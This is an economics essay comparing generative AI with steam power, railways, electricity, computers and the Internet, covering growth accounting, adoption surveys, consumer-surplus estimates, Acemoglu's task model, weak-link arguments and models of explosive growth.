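James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain still got about as much power from water wheels as from steam, roughly 160,000 horsepower from each. Steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, but income from the engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so this growth added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

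Water power was cheaper than steam for most users. In a textile mill near Manchester, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower. High-pressure engines eventually cut this to 5 pounds, but they needed stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost per horsepower had fallen to £8. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, dates steam's greatest impact to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

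The slow growth of the early Industrial Revolution is less surprising given that the steam engine, its most famous invention, was still a minor source of power. Steam therefore cannot have been the main cause of British growth before 1830. Crafts thinks steam's contribution was also too small to dominate growth later in the century.

### Social saving and the American railways

Growth accounting gives a technology credit for the whole return on the money people put into it, even if they would otherwise have put the money into something nearly as good. Social saving subtracts the alternative. It is the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best technology, as a share of national income:

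*social saving = (unit cost with the alternative − unit cost with the technology) × units of work ÷ national income*

Suppose railways carry 100 million ton-miles of freight at 1 cent per ton-mile in a country with a national income of $100 million, and canals would charge 3 cents. Sending the same freight by canal would cost an extra $2 million, so the social saving from railways is 2 percent of national income. But people would send less freight at 3 cents. If they sent only 60 million ton-miles, and demand fell steadily as the price rose, shippers would lose about $1.6 million. The social saving formula therefore overstates the direct cost of losing a technology.

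Estimates of how much a single technology contributed are often small. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that without Watt's steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. Mill owners would have used water wheels and the older Newcomen engines instead.

The economist Robert Fogel made the method famous in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He estimated what it would have cost to move the farm produce of 1890 by wagon, river and canal, and put the saving from railways at about 2.7 percent of national income. The saving would have been about 1.8 percent if Americans without railways had dug more canals and improved their roads. In an economy growing at 4 percent a year, a loss of 2.7 percent would amount to about eight months' growth. Fogel concluded, in a line that Crafts quotes, that "no single innovation was vital for economic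 growth in the nineteenth century". Many historians had previously regarded railways as indispensable to American growth.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in a 2016 paper that borrowed Fogel's title. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties, first with the railways and waterways of 1870 and then with those of 1890. From these routes they worked out each county's market access, which is roughly the number of people it can trade with, giving less weight to those who cost more to reach. A new railway can improve market access in a county hundreds of miles away if farmers there can now sell to towns along the line.

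Farmland rose substantially in value where market access improved. From this relationship, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent. Because income from farmland was only a small part of national income, the annual loss comes to about 3.2 percent of national income, roughly a fifth more than Fogel's 2.7 percent. They disagree more with Fogel about how well other transport could have replaced the railways. Fogel thought that new canals and better roads could make up about a third of the loss, while Donaldson and Hornbeck found that they would have helped much less.

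The results differ because Fogel took the freight that railways actually carried and calculated what it would have cost to move it without them. Donaldson and Hornbeck used land prices, which also reflect what farmers did differently once they could reach more buyers, such as growing crops that would not have been worth sending by wagon. But they had to rely on a model of trade to turn differences between counties into a national total because, as in the television studies, comparing places cannot by itself reveal a gain that reached all of them. Both estimates cover only agriculture, so they leave out passengers and most of what railways did for factories.

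The answer also depends on the country. Canals already served Birmingham and Manchester before the railways, and the British studies that Crafts cites found that railways had little effect on where industry settled. A farmer on the American plains, far from any navigable river, had a much worse alternative to the railway.

### The alternative in use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that historians pay too much attention to when people invented things and too little to what they used. He judges a technology's importance by how much better it is than the alternatives, rather than by how widely people use it. Almost every office has paper clips, for example, but an office without them would manage well with staples.

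This is a good rule, and it explains why Watt's engine mattered so little in 1800, but applying it requires deciding what counts as better. Comparing steam and water by cost per horsepower leaves out an advantage of steam that Rosenberg and Trajtenberg emphasise in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*. Water power was cheap, but a factory that used it needed a suitable river and climate. An owner with a steam engine could build in a city, close to workers, suppliers and customers. Crafts thinks such gains may have been much more important after 1850, and his figures for steam do not include them.

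### Why the gains arrive late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Arithmetic explains a lot of this paradox. In the early 1990s, the stock of computer hardware in American businesses grew by 17.5 percent a year but accounted for only 1.4 percent of income, so it could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists had expected more.

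The rest of the delay comes from other things people must build or change before they benefit much from a technology. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. When owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some energy but left the work much as it was.

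The greater gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But these changes often meant building a new factory, and owners whose old factories still made money had good reason to wait.

American manufacturing productivity grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919, then by 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s, some forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. Crafts cites an estimate by David and Gavin Wright that individual electric motors accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the growth in the 1920s. Because manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, the motors added about 0.7 points to national productivity growth, which was most of electricity's contribution in that decade. The estimate compares industries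 that adopted the motors to different extents. If the industries that adopted them most were also modernising in other ways, it overstates electricity's contribution.

Economists call this further work co-invention. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health technology workers were more likely to cut their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later, and had gained little from the extra spending.

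Co-invention can also make productivity appear to fall. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its operations around new software. Output drops to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent because statisticians do not count the redesign as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to ordinary work and produce $12 million a year. Measured productivity is now 20 percent above its original level, but some of that gain is the return on the redesign, an investment that was never counted.

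Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, after a line that dips before it rises. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16 percent above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software were counted.

The J-curve is plausible, but people can use it to excuse almost any disappointing technology, because one that never raises productivity will also look bad in its first decade. A dip in productivity is therefore not evidence that a rise will follow. Better evidence would be that companies were spending heavily on reorganisation, and that those which started earliest were already ahead in productivity.

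### Deciding what belongs to a technology

The growth credited to steam depends heavily on whether the total includes railways. At its peak in 1850–1870, steam added 0.38 percentage points to Britain's annual growth, of which railways contributed 0.26. Without railways, steam's contribution in those years falls to 0.12 points, and its peak moves to 1870–1910, when engines in mines and factories added 0.14.

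AI presents the same difficulty. The economist Carlota Perez divides the period since the 1770s into five technological revolutions. She dates the latest, the information technology revolution, from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, and regards AI as a development within it. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI is a new general purpose technology, an extension of information technology, part of a broader technology of data science, or not a general purpose technology at all.

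The main argument for separating AI from computers is that AI may change how people make discoveries. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing three inventions. The light bulb made workers more productive, but the direct gains stopped growing once every workplace had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, prompted further inventions and kept improving, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The compound microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues call it an invention of a method of invention, and argue that such inventions can raise growth for a sustained period by making research cheaper. The effect on growth could still fade if new discoveries become harder to make.

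They find substantial evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the first Industrial Revolution in similar terms. He sees its essence as a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth at the time. He thinks AI could be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution if it also makes research more productive. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, likewise considers AI probably distinct from earlier computing.

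How technologies are grouped can decide whether AI gets any credit of its own. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 10 percent. Under Perez's classification, that gain belongs to an information revolution that was already fifty years old, and AI is not ranked separately. If AI is treated as a separate technology, it gets credit for the whole 10 percent, but crediting the same gain to the computers it runs on would count the gain twice, as with email and search.

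How much credit a technology gets also depends on how fast the economy is assumed to grow without it. Baily and colleagues point out that generative AI may be no more important than earlier advances in information technology, whose effects are already included in the historical growth trend. In that case growth might continue at its usual rate, and an economist looking for an acceleration would credit AI with nothing, even though growth might have slowed without it as companies ran out of new uses for older software.

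Growth accounting by industry is hardest to apply to technologies used to make discoveries. Microscope makers have always been a tiny part of the economy, so multiplying their productivity growth by their share of output gives an estimated contribution to growth of almost zero. But biologists could not have seen bacteria without a microscope, and the discovery that germs cause disease led to antibiotics and safer surgery. If a chemist uses AI to find a better material for batteries, the gain will appear mostly in the battery industry's figures. Some of the credit should go to AI, but economists have no agreed way to divide it among the AI, the chemist and the computers involved.

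## How does AI measure up so far?

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the Internet, but it is much harder to show that AI has raised output or saved lives. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and may not apply elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries.

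Comparing technologies at the same age requires a starting date for each. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) start from the first mass-market product. They chose three dates, partly by asking ChatGPT: August 1981 for the personal computer, when the IBM PC was released; April 1995 for the Internet, when the American government opened the network to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released. The Apple II had been on sale since 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's spread look even slower. AI's spread would also look slower if counted from voice assistants such as Siri, which predate ChatGPT by about a decade.

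*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* is a quarterly series based on a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Its questions about AI are worded almost the same as the questions about computers in government surveys from 1984. The adoption rate reached 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when ChatGPT was three and a half years old. Only 20 percent of Americans used a personal computer after three years, and use took 22 years to reach 70 percent. The Internet reached 20 percent after two years and 60 percent after seven, so steady growth between those points would put it at about 32 percent after three and a half years. The Internet figures cover people of all ages, including the very old, so AI's real lead is probably somewhat smaller.

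AI use at work is also ahead of early computer use. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 45.2 percent of employed adults used AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, while 25 percent of workers used a computer in 1984. These estimates are less exact than they look, since an early version of the adoption paper put overall AI use in late 2024 at 39 percent and the version published in *Management Science* put it at 45 percent.

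### Users who already own the equipment

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one in seven people in the world. No earlier technology could have gained so many users in under four years, because people had to buy equipment before they could use it. To use the Internet in 1995, they needed a computer, a modem and a subscription, but people who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already had a phone or laptop and only had to open a web page.

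Counting users overstates AI's importance relative to the computer. A family that bought a $2,000 computer in 1984 presumably expected at least $2,000 of benefit from it, while someone who uses a free chatbot has shown only that they find it worth the effort of typing. AI compares less favorably with television, which spread very quickly even though sets were expensive.

The early survey results support this explanation. Bick and colleagues found in 2024 that 34 percent of adults used AI outside work, while only 5 percent had used a computer at home in 1984. At work, where employers had paid for the computers, 27 percent used AI in 2024 and 25 percent had used a computer in 1984. Most of AI's early lead came from use outside work, for which people in 1984 had to buy their own computer. Low cost is a real advantage because it lets a useful technology reach people sooner, but AI's lead is partly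 due to the phones and networks that already existed.

Counting firms gives a much lower figure than counting workers. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compares the 18 percent figure with the 41 percent of workers who used generative AI for their jobs and the 78 percent of the labour force who worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three could be right. If a town has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 910, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use it but 91 percent of workers are at a firm that does. Most of those 910 people may never use it themselves, and employees of the small firms may use it without telling anyone.

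Surveys also disagree about how often people use AI. Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 American employees found that half used AI at work at some point in the year but only 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, using the survey by Bick and colleagues, reports that 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week by the second quarter. A few months of growth cannot explain most of that difference.

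### Many occupations, few tasks

AI is already used across a wide range of occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But adoption was above 70 percent in only one occupation in six, and it was not that high for any single task. The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

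AI use is highest in jobs that involve working with information and lowest in physical jobs, ranging from 87.3 percent of computer research scientists to 5.3 percent of animal caretakers. Some of the differences between jobs have little to do with what AI can do. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although a standard prediction based on their tasks was 61 percent. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably hold them back. Special education teachers, who have more freedom in how they work, use it about twice as much as predicted.

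Even within one occupation, some people use AI for many tasks while their colleagues use it for none. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that people will use AI more as they gain experience. It could also mean that the people who found AI most useful were the first to try it.

AI's share of working time is still small. Workers used generative AI during 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. That is about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use it. Workers reported saving 2.2 percent of their hours, or 53 minutes a week. These savings are their own estimates of how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, which people may not judge well.

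The same share of the average American's three hours of work a day comes to about 11 minutes, compared with 157 minutes of television. The true total is higher because this excludes AI use outside work, but that use would have to average about 146 minutes a day to close the gap.

### What users want in exchange for giving it up

AI could still be worth a lot to users who spend little time on it, as maps are. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, while the main companies earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. Collis calculated the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month.

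In a newer study, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each user whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Across all users, this comes to an annual surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. All of that increase came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly after March.

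The averages depend heavily on a small share of users. About 12 percent refused $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average. The median user wanted $11.48. If every user valued AI at that amount, the March total would be about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published one. The average is still the right basis for a total, because the gains of heavy users count too. But the question was hypothetical, and some people who turned down $500 might take it if the money were real. Others might hold out for far more, which would make the estimate too low.

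The estimate for 2024 is weaker because it uses the $98 average from the July 2025 survey. The rise from $97 billion to $116 billion therefore comes entirely from growth in the number of users. When the researchers asked a small sample of 502 people the question in December 2024, the median answer was 52 cents.

The median user's $11.48 a month is about $138 a year. That is slightly less than the median American wanted for giving up instant messaging in 2017, even before adjusting for inflation, and a tiny fraction of the figure for search engines. One reason may be that someone who loses ChatGPT can go back to a search engine. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues that going from life offline to the mobile Internet changed most consumers' lives much more than going from Google searches to AI prompts. It calls matching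 the Internet's impact between 1995 and 2020 "a very high bar".

Goolsbee and Klenow estimated that the Internet was worth $1,200 a year to a user with an income of $60,000, but the commercial Internet was about eleven years old by then, and nobody measured its value to users when it was three. When AI users are asked what they would accept to give it up, the average answer comes to about $1,500 a year, which would already put AI ahead of the Internet, but the median answer would put it far behind. The methods also differ, and asking people what they would accept tends to give higher numbers.

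### More code and fewer extra releases

Workers often finish individual tasks much faster with AI. In two of the experiments Baily and colleagues list, call centre operators became 14 percent more productive and programmers completed tasks almost 56 percent faster. These experiments measure only one step in the work, and the gain can shrink considerably before it reaches a customer.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software from the writing of code to its release. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. One possible reason is that programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. For example, if a release takes 100 hours and 36 of them are spent writing code, making the writing 2.8 times as fast cuts those 36 hours to about 13 and the total to about 77. The team can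 then produce 30 percent more releases in the same time. The extra code may also be worth less than the code programmers would have written anyway, which is consistent with the download figures.

Company profits show no clear change either. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37 percent of firms reported that AI had any effect on their profits, the same share as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 27 to 40 percent. But profit is a poor measure of how much a technology adds to the economy. If AI halves every accounting firm's costs and competition forces fees down by the same amount, the firms' profits stay the same and their clients get the gain. The survey figure also doesn't distinguish a 1 percent gain from a 50 percent gain.

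### Productivity and AI spending

American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and statisticians had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

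That is a real improvement, but three of the nearly seven years since late 2019 had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have caused the early part of it. The average for the whole period does not show how much generative AI added later. The period also includes the pandemic, when many low-wage businesses closed and then reopened.

Workers' reports of saved time give a rough idea of how much AI could have added to productivity growth recently. According to the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, also by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of work hours saved rose from 1.6 percent in early 2025 to 2.2 percent in early 2026. If workers had used all the additional time to produce more, AI would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth that year. In their 2024 paper, they estimated that time savings of 1.4 percent could raise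 productivity by 1.1 percent. At that rate, the contribution falls to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of official productivity growth. It would be even lower if workers spent some of the saved time on longer breaks.

Building AI also raises GDP, whether or not anyone benefits from using it. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while business investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). A data centre adds to output during construction, even if it later stands empty. By contrast, GDP mostly missed the benefits of broadcast television and free websites.

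The investment figures overstate the net effect, though. If an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP does not change. Rainey also reports that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent. Some of the workers and materials that went into data centres would otherwise have gone into houses.

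Economists disagree about what to expect next. In his 2025 interview with Krugman, Brynjolfsson said he had bet Robert Gordon, who proposed the indoor plumbing test, that productivity growth in the 2020s would significantly exceed the Congressional Budget Office's projections. Brynjolfsson pointed to gains at companies using AI in call centres, coding and sales, and expected them to spread as businesses reorganised. Baily and colleagues think it is too early to be confident in either the optimistic or the sceptical view. The result of the bet will not show how much AI contributed, because productivity growth could also change for other reasons.

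The sceptics' best comparison is with the late 1990s. Productivity growth rose to about 3 percent a year in the first years of the commercial Internet, well above the latest annual figure for AI. But businesses had been buying computers for decades by then, and Brynjolfsson credits large business software systems more than the Internet.

### Breast cancer scans and protein structures

AI's best-tested contribution to health is probably in breast cancer screening. A trial reported by Hernström and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk scans went to one radiologist instead of two. Screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and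 5.0 in the ordinary group, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group.

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. A 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet* counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, which screening had missed or which had grown quickly. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that screening with AI was no worse, and it took radiologists much less work. The trial has not shown that fewer women died, so it provides no estimate of added years of life to compare with the gains from vaccines or antibiotics.

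In science, the organisers of a 2020 competition independently tested AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. They gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so AlphaFold could not have copied the answers. Its median score was about 92 out of 100. Two of its developers, Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The competition tested whether the predicted shapes were right. It is hard to work out how many drugs or other discoveries have resulted from them that would not have happened otherwise, just as it is hard to work out how much credit the microscope deserves for the discoveries made with it.

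Neither of these systems is a chatbot, and AlphaFold won the competition two years before ChatGPT came out. The figures for users, time and consumer surplus cover generative AI, so including cancer screening and protein structures means measuring a broader technology that started earlier.

### AI and its predecessors at the same age

The table uses ChatGPT's release as the starting date for AI, and the comparators' ages are given where they differ.

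| Measure | AI now | Comparator at the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Adults using it | 62 percent of Americans aged 18–64 | Personal computer: 20 percent. Internet: about 32 percent, estimated between two readings |
| Workers using it for their jobs | 45 percent | Personal computer: 25 percent. Internet: no separate figure |
| Firms using it | 22 percent | No comparable figure |
| Time | 6.3 percent of work hours; no matching figure for leisure | Computer and Internet: no figure. Television: 4.5 hours a day in households with a set in 1950 |
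| Value to the average user | About $1,500 a year | Internet: no figure at this age; about 2 percent of income at eleven years |
| Value to the median user | About $138 a year | Internet: no figure at this age; $17,530 for search engines alone at 22 years |
| National productivity growth, all causes | 2.1 percent in the latest year | Internet: about 3 percent a year in the late 1990s. Personal computer: no matching figure |
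| Technology's own contribution to productivity growth | At most about half a point a year, from workers' reports | Internet: no separate figure; 1.86 points a year for all information technology, 1996–2000 |
| Life expectancy | No estimate | Sulfa drugs: 0.4 to 0.7 years after six years |

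## What would AI have to do to match the Industrial Revolution?

To match the Industrial Revolution, AI would have to raise the rate of economic growth and keep it high for generations. Income per person grew by far less than 0.1 percent a year before 1800, and now grows by about 2 percent a year in the United States, the leading economy. AI could repeat this change by adding another 2 percentage points, for growth of about 4 percent a year, or by multiplying growth by 20 again, for about 40 percent. At 40 percent, an income of $1,000 would rise to nearly $29,000 in a decade.

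Even 4 percent annual growth in income per person would be unprecedented for the leading economy, where the trend has never exceeded about 3 percent. The economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. South Korea and China grew much faster for decades, but they could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed.

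Sceptics about AI usually begin with this record of steady growth. It shows that a technology can be as useful as electricity without raising the trend growth rate. Electricity may have kept growth going as the gains from steam ran out, and AI could do the same as the gains from computers run out. But the record doesn't prove that AI can't raise the trend, because the same argument in 1750 would have ruled out growth of 2 percent.

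### Making existing tasks cheaper

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper:

*productivity gain = affected tasks' share of costs × average saving on those tasks*

Suppose a hospital spends 5 percent of its budget on typing up notes, and new software cuts that cost by 40 percent. The hospital can then treat the same patients for 2 percent less. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, lets economists add up such savings across the whole economy, as long as each is small.

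*AI Economics* (2026) splits the formula into four factors, which makes it easy to rebuild Acemoglu's estimate for the ten years after 2024.

| Factor | Acemoglu's input |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20 percent |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23 percent |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27 percent |
| Labour's share of the task's cost | 53.5 percent |

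Multiplying the first two factors gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Multiplying all four gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, which an economy growing at 2 percent a year achieves in four months. Acemoglu thinks the true figure could be nearer 0.5 percent, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

Later evidence has mostly changed the estimated share of tasks that AI affects. The 23 percent was the weakest input because it came from a study of computer vision, which companies often have to build specially for each use. Chatbots can be tried without building anything. In surveys by Bick and colleagues, American workers used AI for 6.3 percent of their work hours and estimated that it saved them another 2.2 percent. Work that would have taken 8.5 hours therefore took 6.3, a saving of 26 percent, almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed. But the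 affected work was about 8 percent of the total, well above the 4.6 percent he expected after ten years.

With these figures, his formula already gives a gain of about 1.2 percent. That result assumes that workers estimated their time savings correctly and used the saved time to produce more. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

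The share of tasks also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses the same framework, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. This rule excludes a job at 49 percent, even though AI might save the person doing it a great deal of time.

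No plausible change to the first two inputs would produce another Industrial Revolution. If AI affected every task in the economy and the average saving stayed the same, the formula would give a gain of about 14 percent, or seven years of ordinary growth. The gain would also be one-time, so growth would return to its old rate once every company had adopted AI.

The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. His formula measures savings on tasks that people already do. It doesn't count new drugs or materials that AI helps to discover, and it mostly omits tasks that nobody did before because they cost too much. The objection is fair, though it doesn't show that these other effects will be large.

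### Weak links

If AI made some tasks almost free, the savings would no longer be small and Hulten's theorem would not apply. The effect on the economy would then depend on how well the cheap tasks could replace the others, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one thing can largely make up for a shortage of another, as butter can for margarine, but if it is below 1, it can't, as with left and right shoes.

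Suppose that half of all tasks, by cost, are open to automation, and that the elasticity between the two halves is 0.5. If *a* is the amount of automated work and *b* the amount of other work, each compared with today, then

*output = 1 ÷ (0.5/a + 0.5/b)*

The table shows what happens when the amount of other work stays the same.

| Automated work, compared with today | Total output, compared with today |
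|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times |

Even if half of all tasks become free, output only doubles. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in automated work, after which the economy has more of it than it can use. If the people who used to do the automated half move to the other half and are just as good at it, the amount of other work doubles and output quadruples. That would be an enormous change, but well short of the rise in world income per person between 1800 and 2000, which was roughly tenfold on standard estimates and more than 30-fold on DeLong's.

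Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones therefore expects growth to speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In the example above, with other work held constant, automating 90 percent of tasks would multiply output by 10 and automating 99 percent would multiply it by 100, so automating the next 9 percent would add more output than automating the first 90 percent.

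AI companies have already run into this problem in their own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now get code from AI faster than people can review it.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied a task model to American growth since the 1950s to estimate how long weak links might delay growth. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

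Their projections for AI are modest at first. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from the paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth becomes detectable only some time after 2100. But the result depends heavily on how quickly machines improve at everything else. In the fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30 percent by then, because he expects automation sooner than Jones does.

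Weak links are the strongest reason to doubt that a very capable chatbot would transform the economy by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that growth could ever accelerate. Each earlier invention left much work for humans, and a system that could do nearly all of that work would be a different case. Nobody has measured the elasticity for such a system, and the value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

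### Ideas that produce more researchers

Lasting growth depends on new ideas, so AI's best chance of matching the Industrial Revolution is to do research. Economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation like this:

*new ideas per year = (research effort)^λ × (existing ideas)^(1 − β)*

"Ideas" here means the level of technology, so twice the ideas means twice the productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by existing ideas gives the growth rate:

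*growth rate of ideas = (research effort)^λ ÷ (existing ideas)^β*

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as ideas accumulate. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate by about 30 percent. Rich countries have kept growing at 2 percent partly by training many more scientists, which they can't do forever.

For most of history, better ideas made it possible to feed more people, some of whom had new ideas. That loop weakened when families in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if better technology produced more artificial researchers. Suppose machines do all the research, and every doubling of ideas doubles the research they can do. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of ideas then raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If λ is 1 and β is 2, each doubling halves the growth rate, because ideas get harder to find faster than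 machine research grows. Growth accelerates when λ/β, the return to research effort, is greater than 1.

Fully automating research is therefore not enough to make growth accelerate. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines.

Machines that replace workers could also raise growth without new ideas. Today a company that keeps buying equipment eventually runs short of people to operate it, so each additional machine adds less. If AI could do the operators' work, the company could expand its workforce along with its equipment. Suppose an AI system costs $50,000 to build and earns $25,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvested all the earnings would have 50 percent more systems every year, as long as chips and electricity stayed cheap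 and customers kept paying the same price.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, combined these arguments in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, and found that many standard growth models predict it once machines can replace people in producing both goods and ideas. He concluded that it was plausible this century but far from certain.

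Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI similarly concluded in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but they saw no grounds for high confidence. The main objections they considered included regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. At 30 percent a year, output would grow almost 14-fold in a decade. If each dollar of output needed as much energy as it does now, energy use would have to grow just as much, and people would have to approve and build the power stations.

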